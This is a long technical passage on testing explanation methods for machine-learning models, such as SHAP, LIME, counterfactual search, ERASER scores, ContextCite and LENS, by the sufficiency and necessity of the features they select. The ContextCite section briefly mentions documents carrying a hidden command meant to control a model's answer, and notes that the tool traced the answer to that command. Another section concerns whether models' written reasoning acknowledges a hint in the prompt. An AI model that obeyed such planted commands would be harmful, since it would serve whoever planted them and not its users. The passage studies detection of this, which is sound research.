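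Searches for sufficient sets have the same weakness. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that scores only taste, applied to the review "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing". If a mask hides the first "amazing" and the word "smell", the model links the second "amazing" to the taste. {Tastes, second "amazing"} then counts as a minimal sufficient set, although the model didn't use the second "amazing" to score the full review. The Shapley values reflect this better, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

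### Gradient methods

Gradient-based methods measure how the output responds to small changes in the features. They can disagree with Shapley values even on a function as simple as min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers. Camburu and colleagues recall an example from the paper that introduced integrated gradients, in which x₁ is 1, x₂ is 3 and the output is 1. With a baseline of zero for both features, integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 3). The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because changing only one feature from its baseline leaves the output at 0.

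Both features are necessary if removal means setting a feature to 0, since the output then falls to 0. For small changes, only x₁ matters, because x₂ could drop from 3 to 1 without changing the output. A score of 0 from integrated gradients therefore doesn't show that the feature can be removed without changing the output. The paper that introduced the method called the choice between the two answers subjective.

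The plain gradient at the input is closer to a test of necessity. The product x₁x₂ is a smooth version of the rule that requires both features, and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ is a smooth version of the rule that accepts either. When both features are 1, the gradient with respect to each feature is 1 for the first function and 0 for the second. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each feature 1/2 in both cases, as the Shapley value does.

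Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) compared gradient-based methods on image classifiers in *Interpreting Interpretations*. They tested whether removing the highest-ranked pixels quickly lowered the score, and whether adding those pixels to a blank image quickly raised it. Some methods did better on the removal test and others on the addition test, and none was best at both. They explain the difference with the function max(x₁, x₂), where x₁, x₂ and an unused third feature all equal 1. Removing x₁ doesn't change the output because x₂ remains, so a removal test can't give a method credit for ranking x₁ first and the unused feature second. Adding x₁ alone produces the full output, so an addition test can give credit for that ranking.

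### Scores for irrelevant features

The confusion between "both" and "either" concerns features that matter to the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that Shapley values can also give credit to features that don't. They call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and *irrelevant* otherwise. By the hitting-set theorem, an irrelevant feature doesn't belong to any minimal necessary set either, so it is never needed to keep the prediction or to change it.

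*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, in which the case to be explained has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (the case to be explained) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

As long as x₁ is 1, the output is 1, and if x₁ changes, so does the output. The set {x₁} is the only minimal sufficient set and the only minimal necessary set. But if all four inputs are equally common, the Shapley value of x₁ is 0 and that of x₂ is 0.25.

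The average output is 0.75. Fixing x₁ first raises it to 1, a gain of 0.25. Fixing x₂ first raises the average to 1.25, and fixing x₁ afterwards lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. These cancel, so x₁ gets a score of 0. Fixing x₂ adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so x₂ gets the average, 0.25. All of this credit comes from inputs in which x₁ is 0, so the score doesn't measure what x₂ does when x₁ has its actual value.

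In *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) shows that changing the two outputs for x₁ = 0 can give x₂ any score while x₁'s score stays at 0. Létoffé and colleagues also construct continuous models with the same problem, so it doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output.

An irrelevant feature can also get a nonzero Shapley value in yes-or-no decisions. Huang and Marques-Silva's first example is a logical formula that could describe a lender who requires savings from employees and a guarantor from everyone else. An employee with a guarantor but no savings is refused. The guarantor is irrelevant because this lender never considers an employee's guarantor. If all eight combinations of the three features are equally common, the Shapley values are −1/4 for being an employee, −3/8 for the lack of savings and +1/8 for the guarantor. The applicant might reasonably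 think that the guarantor helped a little. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no classifiers with any number of features.

In a follow-up, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva looked for such rankings in published decision trees. In a tree for diagnosing meningitis, at least one irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one, ignoring signs, for 151 of 768 possible inputs. In a tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe, this happened for 82 of 486. For five other classifiers, built from public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5 to 33.3 per cent of the inputs tested. The calculations assume that every combination of feature values is equally common, so they don't show how often real patients would get a misleading ranking.

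SHAP also introduces error because it only estimates Shapley values. On six datasets where Huang and Marques-Silva could calculate the exact values, SHAP ranked all the features in the correct order for only 3.5 per cent of 3,200 inputs.

### Replies to the objection

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* answers several criticisms of the earlier papers, including that the counterexamples are artificial. The published trees partly address this, but Huang and Marques-Silva also reply that "*no* sound theory can withstand a *single* counterexample". That is a fair reply to anyone who claims that irrelevant features always score 0, but it is less persuasive to someone who uses SHAP as a rough guide and wants to know how often it is wrong.

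Critics also pointed out that Shapley values can be defined in other ways, such as with a fixed baseline. Huang and Marques-Silva report that they found even more problems in their first experiments with baselines. The two-feature example also has a problem when the baseline is all zeros, because the irrelevant x₂ scores 1 while x₁ scores only 0.5.

The most important criticism is that Shapley values and minimal sets may measure different kinds of importance. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that they can't see how a score could be meaningful without being misleading if it is 0 for the only feature that determines the prediction. They also cite an early paper on Shapley explanations, which stated that a feature with no influence on the prediction receives a contribution of 0.

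With independent draws, a feature that the model never uses scores 0, but a feature that has no influence on one applicant's decision may not. This lender's model uses the guarantor for applicants who aren't employees, so the guarantor scores 1/8 even for the refused employee. To someone who knows nothing else about the applicant, learning that there is a guarantor raises the chance of approval from 1/2 to 3/4, which an auditor studying the lender's rule in general might want to know. But the score would mislead the refused employee, because the guarantor could not have made any difference for this person.

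The objection therefore refutes a common reading of SHAP, that the feature with the highest score is the one most responsible for this prediction. It doesn't show that the scores are wrong as averages. Létoffé and colleagues go further and call for reassessing the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. That seems justified where a conclusion depends on what determined individual predictions, but less so where the scores only summarised average effects.

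### Repaired scores

Marques-Silva attributes the problem to SHAP's choice of v, not to Shapley's formula. The formula divides up whatever v measures, which in SHAP is the average output. An early compromise replaced the output with 1 if the prediction matches the original and 0 otherwise. This works for the two-feature example, where x₁ then scores 1/2 and x₂ scores 0. It doesn't help with yes-or-no classifiers, because it can only leave their scores unchanged or reverse the signs.

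The full repair removes the averaging by setting v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient in the strict sense and to 0 otherwise. *The Explanation Game* (2025) takes this idea from the theory of voting, where a coalition either wins or loses. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on database queries, similarly contrasts SHAP's average with a 0-or-1 version that it calls the "drastic" Shapley value. The table compares the three versions for the refused employee.

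| Choice of v | Being an employee | Lack of savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | −1/4 | −3/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of cases with the same prediction | 1/4 | 3/8 | −1/8 |
| 1 if the set is sufficient, otherwise 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

With the full repair, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores also don't depend on the numbers the model assigns to its classes, so the method works for classes such as "beach" and "cinema". Other researchers have proposed alternatives. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) mentions one group that uses several measures of voting power, and *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) adds the Banzhaf index, which gives every set the same weight. For the first loan applicant, the repaired Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same as with the zero baseline. The Banzhaf values are 3/4,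 1/4 and 1/4, the same as LIME's coefficients with equal weights.

These scores are harder to calculate. Huang and Marques-Silva consider a family of logical circuits where exact Shapley values are quick to compute but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. A score that is 0 only for irrelevant features would settle that question, so probably no one can compute one quickly for every such circuit. Their first alternative was to list all the minimal sufficient sets and rank features by how often they appear, giving more weight to smaller sets, but there can be too many sets to list.

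nuSHAP avoids the full calculation by estimating the scores from samples and checking sufficiency only against a collection of cases, such as the training data, instead of all possible inputs. A set of features passes if no case in the collection contradicts it. This makes the check fast, but if the collection is small, a set can look sufficient because few cases match it. In July 2026, Marques-Silva described nuSHAP as still a prototype.

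Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using the same sampled inputs for both. They measured agreement among the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 for adults' incomes, 0.05 for an insurance dataset and 0 for images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which is too strong for the iris data but fits the digit data. The comparison can't show which ranking is more useful, because the two tools measure different things.

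Because the repaired scores rely on strict sufficiency, a feature that matters only in one extremely rare combination of values still scores above 0. SHAP's averages would give it almost no weight, which may suit a user who cares only about typical cases.

The repair also leaves the earlier ambiguity. Each feature scores 1/2 at both lenders, although only the pair is sufficient at the lender requiring both features, and each feature is sufficient alone at the lender accepting either. To tell the lenders apart, a user has to look at two of the values used to compute the score. A feature is sufficient by itself if v is 1 for that feature alone, and necessary by itself if v is 0 for all the others together.

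## Testing an explanation for sufficiency and necessity

Those two values, the output from the chosen features alone and the output without them, can also test an explanation that someone else has produced. The tester only has to be able to run the model, and the procedure is the same for words, pixels or boxes on a loan form:

1. Run the model on the full input and note its confidence in the prediction.
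2. Keep only the selected features, replace the rest, and measure how much confidence survives. This tests sufficiency.
3. Replace only the selected features, keep the rest, and measure how far confidence falls. This tests necessity.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with random sets of the same size, to check that the explanation does better than chance.

As with any removal, some of the change may come from the altered input being unlike the training data.

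### Confidence kept and confidence lost

The usual version of this test for text comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the words or sentences that support each answer. Let m(x) be the model's probability for the class it predicts from the full text x. Let r be the selected text, and x∖r the text without it. The two scores are

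comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r).

Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident that a film review is positive. Its confidence falls to 30 per cent without the selected words, and to 85 per cent with only those words. The first drop is the comprehensiveness score, 0.60, and the second is the sufficiency score, 0.05. Both are good results. Sufficiency measures the confidence lost by discarding everything else, so a low score means that the selected words are nearly enough.

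Comprehensiveness measures the necessity of the selected text as a whole. If a review contains two sentences that are each enough for a positive prediction, an explanation that selects both gets a high score, but one that selects only one of them gets a low score because the other sentence keeps the model's confidence high.

Methods such as LIME score every word instead of selecting a set, so DeYoung and colleagues remove or keep only the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and average the results. The table shows the averages for two datasets. In one of them, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "Attention" ranks words by how much weight the model's attention mechanism gives them.

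| Dataset and ranking | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Sentence pairs, attention | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Sentence pairs, random | 0.081 | 0.487 |
| Film reviews, LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews, attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews, random | 0.058 | 0.330 |

The other rows can only be interpreted by comparison with the random rankings. LIME's sufficiency of 0.389 on sentence pairs is better than the 0.487 for random words, though it looks poor on its own. Keeping the words with the most attention was worse than keeping random ones. On film reviews, attention matched the words people had marked better than LIME did, but LIME did better on both tests, so agreement with human judgement can't replace running the model.

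A score near 0 can also mislead. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained classifiers on random strings of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. One attribution method, the plain gradient, strongly favoured certain positions in the string, yet its ERASER scores were about 0 for both measures, much like those of the other methods. The sufficiency of 0, normally a perfect score, only meant here that the model was about equally confident whatever it read. A low sufficiency score supports an explanation only if random selections of the same size score clearly worse.

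### Opposite signs

Whether a higher score is better depends on the paper. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, define both of their measures so that higher is better. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, keep ERASER's names for the two measures but use both to measure how much of the original output remains, so the better direction for each is the opposite of ERASER's. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, study the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Their sufficiency score is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading this reasoning, so lower is better.

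| | Good sufficiency score | Good necessity score |
|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | Low | High (as "comprehensiveness") |
| Huang and Chan | High | High |
| Rezaee and colleagues | High | Low (as "comprehensiveness") |
| Jia and colleagues | Low | High |

If the film review example used survival instead of loss, its scores would be 0.85 for sufficiency and 0.30 for comprehensiveness. A reader who read those scores by ERASER's sign convention would reject a good explanation. Verbal descriptions can also mislead. Kamp and colleagues swap the two deletions in their text, although their formulas match ERASER's. It is best to check the formula, or at least whether the score measures loss or survival.

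### Credit and income models

Mothilal, Tan and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP rankings by searching for counterfactual examples. They used models for three datasets: the incomes of US adults (8 features), LendingClub loans (8 features) and German credit (20 features). For each of 200 test inputs per dataset, they asked for between one and eight counterfactuals, using both DiCE and Wachter and colleagues' search. Let F be the number of different counterfactuals found, divided by the number requested. Then

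necessity of a feature = F(only this feature may change)

sufficiency of a feature = F(any feature may change) − F(any feature except this one may change).

For example, a test might request 4 counterfactuals for each of 200 inputs, or 800 in total. If the search finds 240 of them by changing only the applicant's savings, savings have a necessity of 30 per cent. If it finds all 800 when every feature can change but only 720 when savings are fixed, savings have a sufficiency of 10 per cent.

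On the German credit data, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity above 50 per cent, and many were below 30 per cent. Changing the other 17 features produced almost every counterfactual requested. Sufficiency was close to zero on both the German credit and income data, because the search for counterfactuals succeeded about as often with a top feature fixed as with every feature free to change. Fixing all three top features at once made little difference.

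LendingClub was the exception. One of its features is a loan grade with seven levels, which the company assigns from the applicant's credit score and other information. LIME ranked the grade first for 98 per cent of test inputs, and SHAP for 73 per cent. When only one counterfactual was needed, changing LIME's top feature alone could nearly always produce it. Even so, the top feature's sufficiency stayed below 20 per cent with DiCE.

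We learn little about the borrower from the grade's success, because the grade already summarises the lender's assessment of risk. Telling a rejected applicant that "the decision depended on your grade" is correct, but it doesn't explain what the grade depended on.

### What the low scores show

LIME and SHAP could get these results even if they chose the right features, because a search for counterfactuals is a worst-case test. A few exceptions are enough for a feature to fail it. LIME and SHAP scores are averages, so a feature can correctly receive a high score and still have those exceptions.

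The lender's three-feature rule shows how much the result depends on the number of counterfactuals requested. The table covers the applicant with all three features, assuming the search finds every counterfactual that exists, up to the number requested.

| Counterfactuals requested | Necessity of income | Sufficiency of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 75% |

With one counterfactual requested, the search can hold income constant and find the one refused application with that income, so sufficiency is 0 even though income alone keeps the approval in three of four cases. With four requested, necessity drops to 25 per cent because a yes-or-no feature has only one other value and can provide only one counterfactual. The seven-level loan grade has six other values, so its necessity could never exceed 75 per cent when eight counterfactuals were requested.

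A feature can also look sufficient because the search for counterfactuals failed. On LendingClub, Wachter and colleagues' method had trouble finding several different counterfactuals when the top feature was fixed, which raised that feature's measured sufficiency. DiCE, which rewards variety, found more of them, so the higher score came partly from a limitation of the search.

The comparison with "all other features" is also uneven. On German credit it compares one feature with 17, and a group that large has many more ways to change the prediction. Comparing the top three features with three random ones, as in ERASER, would be fairer.

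Still, the German credit results contradict the common assumption that changing the "most important feature" would probably have changed the decision. Even in requests for a single counterfactual, which the limit on yes-or-no features doesn't affect, no top feature had a necessity above 50 per cent. Necessity rose when all three top features could change together, but the search still couldn't find every counterfactual when more than one was requested.

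Necessity broadly followed the rankings. The main exception was LIME's second feature on the income data, which was usually education. Comparing the first, second and third features is fair because each is a single feature.

Counterfactuals can also rank features by how often each one changes. On the German credit dataset, DiCE most often changed the number of existing loans and the number of dependants, which LIME ranked 13th and 18th. They were DiCE's top two features for 98 per cent of test inputs. This partly reflects DiCE's reward for variety. Wachter and colleagues' search, which has no such reward, put the credit amount first, while LIME ranked it 16th.

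### Three explanations of hospital admissions

Mothilal, Tan and colleagues also examined a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. It uses 222 features: 13 from triage, 9 demographic ones such as race and insurance status, and 200 yes-or-no entries for complaints such as chest pain. The triage features were the most important by DiCE's counts, the complaints by LIME's scores, and the demographic features by SHAP's. Across all the features, the LIME and SHAP scores were almost uncorrelated.

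An auditor's conclusions could therefore depend on the tool. With LIME alone, the model would look fair because the patient's complaints seem to drive its predictions. DiCE and SHAP both suggest that demographic features can affect those predictions. Mothilal, Tan and colleagues point out that some demographic details may have a legitimate medical use, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the model is unfair.

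The baseline may explain part of SHAP's result. To save time, Mothilal, Tan and colleagues replaced missing features with their median values. For an uncommon complaint, the median is "absent", so any complaint that a patient doesn't have would score 0. SHAP did give most complaints scores near 0. Their paper shows the same effect with the earlier example, 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂, where SHAP gives x₂ a score of 0 when the baseline is the median and 0.28 when it is the training data.

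None of these objections explains why changing only LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing only its first or second. For about a quarter of patients, the third feature was the triage nurse's rating of how urgent the case was. SHAP's ranking did better, as changing its higher-ranked features produced more counterfactuals than changing lower-ranked ones. No top feature was sufficient for either method. Asked for eight counterfactuals per patient, DiCE found 68 per cent of them, whether or not the top feature could change.

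### A test on geological data

*A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on models that predict whether drilling at a site will find oil or gas. The data came from more than 200 drilled sites, for which experts had rated signs in the seismic record on a scale of 1 to 5.

They replaced the search with direct changes to one feature at a time, so the test measures an average rather than a worst case. Their necessity score is the share of changes to a feature that alter the prediction. For sufficiency, they take the feature's value from a reference case, insert it into cases with the opposite prediction, and count how many predictions switch. In the loan example, giving an income to all five refused applicants would get three of them approved, so income would score 3/5. The other two would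 still be refused because one already has an income and the other would have nothing else.

Chowdhury and colleagues expected a feature's necessity and sufficiency to rise in proportion to its importance. In some cases, however, LIME or SHAP ranked a feature above others that scored higher on necessity or sufficiency. This supports the conclusion of Mothilal, Tan and colleagues without relying on a search for exceptions or a comparison with a larger group of features. Because the data are private, other researchers can't check the result on the same sites.

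### Scores for generated text

A chatbot chooses among all possible next words rather than two or three classes, so Huang and Chan measure changes in the probabilities of all those words. They keep each word of the prompt with a probability equal to its attribution score, which is between 0 and 1. This avoids a sharp cut-off between selected and unselected words. When they drop a word, they replace the numbers that represent it with zeros. The sufficiency score measures how much closer the resulting output is to the original than the output from a completely blank prompt is. For the necessity score, they reverse the probabilities, so they are most likely to drop the words with the highest attribution scores.

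An earlier version of these measures favoured methods that gave high scores to many words. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while the gradient-based method DeepLIFT kept 20. The random scores then beat DeepLIFT on sufficiency, by 0.132 to 0.087, although they contained no information about the model.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of words. With a power of 1/2, for example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 become 0.9 and 0.3, which raises the average chance of keeping a word from 45 to 60 per cent. The ranking of the words stays the same. They repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 per cent and combine the results.

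Methods that did well on one measure often did worse on the other. Huang and Chan compared nine rankings, including a random one, on five datasets with two models, Llama and Mistral. For both models, their own method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average necessity score but came seventh in sufficiency. For one of the models, Input×Gradient, which multiplies each word's representation by the model's sensitivity to it, tied for the best sufficiency score but had a lower necessity score than the random ranking.

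The results suggest that Grad-ELLM covers the evidence broadly, while Input×Gradient is more precise about the few most important words. This fits the difference between the tests, since only the removal test requires a method to find all the evidence. But the results are not very robust. For one model, Grad-ELLM's lead in necessity depended on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where several scores were above 2. Its average over the other four datasets was 0.55, compared with 0.57 for attention. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the prompt.

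### Citations as explanations

When a language model answers a question from supplied documents, a citation can mean either that a passage supports the answer or that the passage led the model to give it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls the first *corroborative* attribution and the second *contributive* attribution. The difference is clearest when the model misreads its source. If a report says that profits fell and the model writes that they rose, no passage supports the model's statement, but the misread sentence may well have led to it.

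ContextCite looks for the passages that led to the answer. It works much like LIME, with each sentence of the documents as a feature:

1. Delete a random selection of sentences and calculate the probability that the model would still write the same statement.
2. Repeat this with other random selections.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability, on a log-odds scale, from which sentences were present. A penalty sets most coefficients to zero, and the rest are the attribution scores.

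In one example, 32 repetitions were enough for a document with 98 sentences. So few can be enough because most statements depend on only a handful of sentences. To evaluate the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove the k highest-scoring sentences and calculate

drop = log p(statement, given all sentences) − log p(statement, given the rest).

If the probability falls from 50 to 5 per cent, the log-probability drops by log 10, or about 2.3. On three datasets with two language models, removing the text ContextCite chose generally caused a larger drop than removing text chosen by attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. When a document contained a hidden command meant to control the model's answer, ContextCite gave that command the highest score more than 95 per cent of the time.

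Removal works less well when two sentences contain the same fact. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so a method that deletes one sentence at a time gives both a score of zero. ContextCite deletes random sets of sentences, which sometimes include both, so its linear model can split the score between them, as LIME does between income and savings for the lender that accepts either. A reader who then deletes only the top-scoring sentence may still see no drop.

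The drop also doesn't show whether the cited sentences are sufficient. Cohen-Wang and colleagues came closer to testing this when they had the model answer again using only the highest-scoring sentences. Its answers became more accurate on two question-answering datasets, probably because the input contained less irrelevant text. This makes the method useful, but it doesn't prove sufficiency, since an improved answer may differ from the original one.

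*SelfCite* (2025) scores a citation both by removing the cited passage and by keeping only that passage. The two results are worth reporting separately because their sum can hide the difference between sufficiency and necessity. If a tester adds the change in log-probability from keeping only the passage to the drop from removing it, the probability with all the documents cancels out. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 80 per cent with all the documents. If the probability stays at 80 per cent whether a passage is the only one kept or the only one removed, that passage is sufficient but not necessary. If it falls to 8 per cent in both cases for another passage, that passage is necessary but not sufficient. Both passages get a total of zero.

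A citation that covers most of the document will easily pass both tests, so SelfCite's benchmark reports the average length of citations along with their accuracy. GPT-4o's citations were about two-thirds longer than Claude 3 Sonnet's but scored slightly lower on accuracy, 65.6 compared with 67.2.

### When the model already knows the answer

Removing a passage may change very little because the model learned the same fact during training. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France and supplies an encyclopedia article. The model might give "Paris" these probabilities:

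| Text supplied with the question | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|
| The whole article | 95% |
| Only the sentence that names the capital | 96% |
| The article without that sentence | 93% |
| Nothing | 92% |

The sentence is sufficient, because keeping only that sentence preserves the answer. It is not necessary, because the model remains confident without it. But the last row shows that the sentence's sufficiency is little evidence that the model used it, since giving the model no text preserves the answer almost as well. ContextCite is designed to give no source for an answer that comes entirely from the model's training. A citation tool that only looks for supporting text would still cite the sentence, and a user could wrongly conclude that the model had relied on it.

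Running the model without any documents is therefore a useful addition to the standard test. The tester can also change the fact instead of deleting it. If the article says a company's head office is in Lyon, and the model's answer changes when the tester replaces "Lyon" with "Nice", the model is using the passage even if it could have answered from memory.

Rezaee and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked language models to write short biographies from lists of facts. They selected the facts behind a particular sentence, gave the model either only those facts or only the others, and had it write the biography again. Another model then scored how well the new text supported the original sentence. With Llama and their own selection method, the score was 0.62 with only the selected facts and 0.51 with only the others. They attribute the high score without the selected facts to the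 model's ability to write plausible text from memory, although the prompt told it to use only the facts supplied.

This explanation is reasonable, but the scoring method may also contribute. It measures only whether the new text supports or contradicts the sentence, with no option for neither. A biography that leaves out someone's date of birth doesn't contradict the original date, so it can still get a moderate score. Even when the model had only a few randomly chosen facts, the average score was 0.41.

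A second measure, based on probabilities, gave a very different result for the same selections. Rezaee and colleagues used a simple baseline that selects facts whose wording matches the sentence. When they removed these facts, the support score was still 0.54. They then measured how likely the model was to write the original sentence, scaled so that an empty prompt scores 0 and the full list scores 1. Removing the matching facts lowered this score to 0.20, and keeping only those facts gave 0.92. By this measure, the facts were nearly sufficient and largely necessary. Because the scale starts from an empty prompt, it discounts what the model could have written from memory.

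Earlier parts of the answer can also be redundant with the source. ContextCite calculates the probability of a statement given what the model has already written. If the first sentence of an answer gives a date and the third repeats it, deleting the source may barely change the third sentence's probability, because the model can copy the date from the first.

The same applies to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Jia and colleagues point out that this reasoning can be sufficient without being necessary. A reader could work out the answer from the reasoning even if the model took the answer directly from the prompt. In one of their necessity measures, they block the model's access to its reasoning and record how much its answer probabilities change.

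To check the blocking test, Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B did so in 54 per cent. Qwen's reasoning was therefore more faithful, so blocking it should have changed the answers more, but it changed them less. Gradient-based measures, which compare how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and in the reasoning, ranked the two models in the expected order. Jia and colleagues conclude that the blocking test alone is not a reliable measure of faithfulness.

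## Producing explanations that report both

Tests like these score an existing explanation. The same two measurements can also guide the search for a new one, which then comes with values for both sufficiency and necessity. One method lists every minimal sufficient set and measures how many outcomes the list covers. Others search for a single set that scores well on both measures, or combine the measures into one probability.

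### Listing the minimal sets

Watson and colleagues built a method called LENS (Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency) on the two shares that they compare to precision and recall. For a set c of feature values and an outcome y, these are

PS(c, y) = P[ f(z) = y, given that z has the values in c ]

PN(c, y) = P[ z has the values in c, given that f(z) = y ],

where z is a random input from a distribution that the user chooses. In the loan example, income has a PS of 3/4 and a PN of 1 for approval, and income with savings has 1 and 2/3.

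The user also sets a threshold τ for PS and an order of preference among the sets, usually with smaller sets first. LENS then works as follows:

1. Sample inputs from the distribution and run the model on them.
2. Go through the candidate sets in order of preference, so that each set comes before any larger set that contains it.
3. Skip a set if it contains one that is already on the list. Otherwise, estimate its PS and add it to the list if the PS reaches τ.
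4. Calculate the joint PN of the list, which is the share of inputs with the outcome that match at least one set on it.

At a threshold of 1, the list for the applicant with all three features consists of {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}. Each set guarantees approval and covers two of the three approved applications. Together they cover all three, so the list fully describes when this lender approves a loan.

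Lower coverage means other people got the same outcome in a different way. Suppose owning a home adds 5 points, so the lender approves every homeowner, and the applicant with an income, savings and a guarantor doesn't own a home. There are now 16 possible applications, and the lender approves 11 of them.

| Threshold for PS | Sets on the list | Approvals covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {income, savings}, {income, guarantor} | 6 of 11 |
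| 0.85 | {income} | 7 of 11 |
| 0.75 | {income}, {savings}, {guarantor} | 10 of 11 |

A higher threshold makes each set more reliable but leaves more approvals unexplained. Watson and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold according to how important it is to find every route to the outcome.

If the PS values are exact, LENS finds all the minimal sets and nothing else. If they are estimates, it adds a set only when a statistical test supports a PS of at least τ. Each test can give a false positive, so a search through 1,000 sets with a 5 per cent risk per test could admit up to about 50 sets whose PS is below τ, unless the user makes the test stricter. In the comparison where Anchors missed the 0.9 threshold for 14 of 100 credit applicants, LENS met it for all 100.

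LENS can also search for changes that reverse a prediction. One film-review model wrongly classified "read book forget movie" as positive. Together, the words "read", "forget" and "movie" were enough to keep that prediction, and replacing any one of them made it negative. A developer can see from the two results that the error needed all three words and did not need "book".

Watson and colleagues compared LENS with SHAP on 50 German credit applications and 25 emails that a model classified as spam or not spam. For each set size from one to nine features, they measured the PS of SHAP's top-ranked features and of the best LENS set. LENS scored higher at every size, but this was almost guaranteed because the "best" LENS set was the one with the highest PS. Still, the result shows that SHAP's top features are often not the most sufficient group of their size.

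The main drawback is that LENS may have to test every possible set. Allowing at most three features per set would reduce the search to about 4,500 sets for an input with 30 features, but the list could miss some minimal sets. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, the same limit still leaves about 80 million sets.

Watson and colleagues reply that people would struggle to use an explanation with so many parts anyway. They recommend grouping the features first. For emails, they used about ten groups, such as the sender, the subject line and the first sentence. Grouping makes the search manageable, but the explanation can't be more precise than the groups, so it might identify the first sentence without showing which of its words mattered.

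### One objective with a weight

For images, Bharti, Yi and Sulam look for one set of pixels that is nearly sufficient and nearly necessary. Their method, in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, uses two gaps:

Δ_suf(S) = | f(x) − f_S(x) |

Δ_nec(S) = | f_rest(x) − f_∅ |.

As before, f_S(x) is the average output when only the features in S keep their values, and f_∅ is the average when none do. Similarly, f_rest(x) is the average when stand-ins replace only S. The method minimises

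α Δ_suf(S) + (1 − α) Δ_nec(S)

over all sets with at most k features. The weight α runs from 0, where only necessity counts, to 1, where only sufficiency does.

The table gives the values for the applicant with all three features and no home, under the original rule and with all eight applications equally common.

| Features | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap | Objective at α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
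| Income | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/16 |
| Income and savings | 0 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Savings and guarantor | 1/2 | 3/8 | 7/16 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The whole application gets a perfect score, so the method needs a limit on the number of features. With a limit of two, the best explanations are income with savings and income with a guarantor, which each score 1/16.

A low objective limits both gaps. If the objective is ε, the sufficiency gap is at most ε/α and the necessity gap is at most ε/(1 − α), because neither term can be negative. For income with savings, both limits are 1/8. An uneven weight makes one limit nearly useless. With an objective of 0.05 and α = 0.9, the sufficiency gap is at most 0.056, but the necessity gap could be as large as 0.5.

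The weight also affects which features the method selects. Bharti, Yi and Sulam tested this with a model that predicts from ten features whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. When they allowed three features, the selected set moved steadily away from the purely necessary one as α increased. When they allowed six, it changed considerably as soon as sufficiency had any weight.

### When the two kinds of set overlap

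When sufficiency and necessity are defined using averages, a sufficient set that stays sufficient as features are added must share a feature with every necessary set, provided the tolerance is small enough. Under the same condition, a necessary set that stays necessary as features are added must share a feature with every sufficient set. If both sets keep their properties as features are added, their union is both sufficient and necessary. Because the two sets share at least one feature, a sufficient set of 10 pixels and a necessary set of 30 have a union of 30 to 39 pixels. If one set contains the other, the larger set has both properties.

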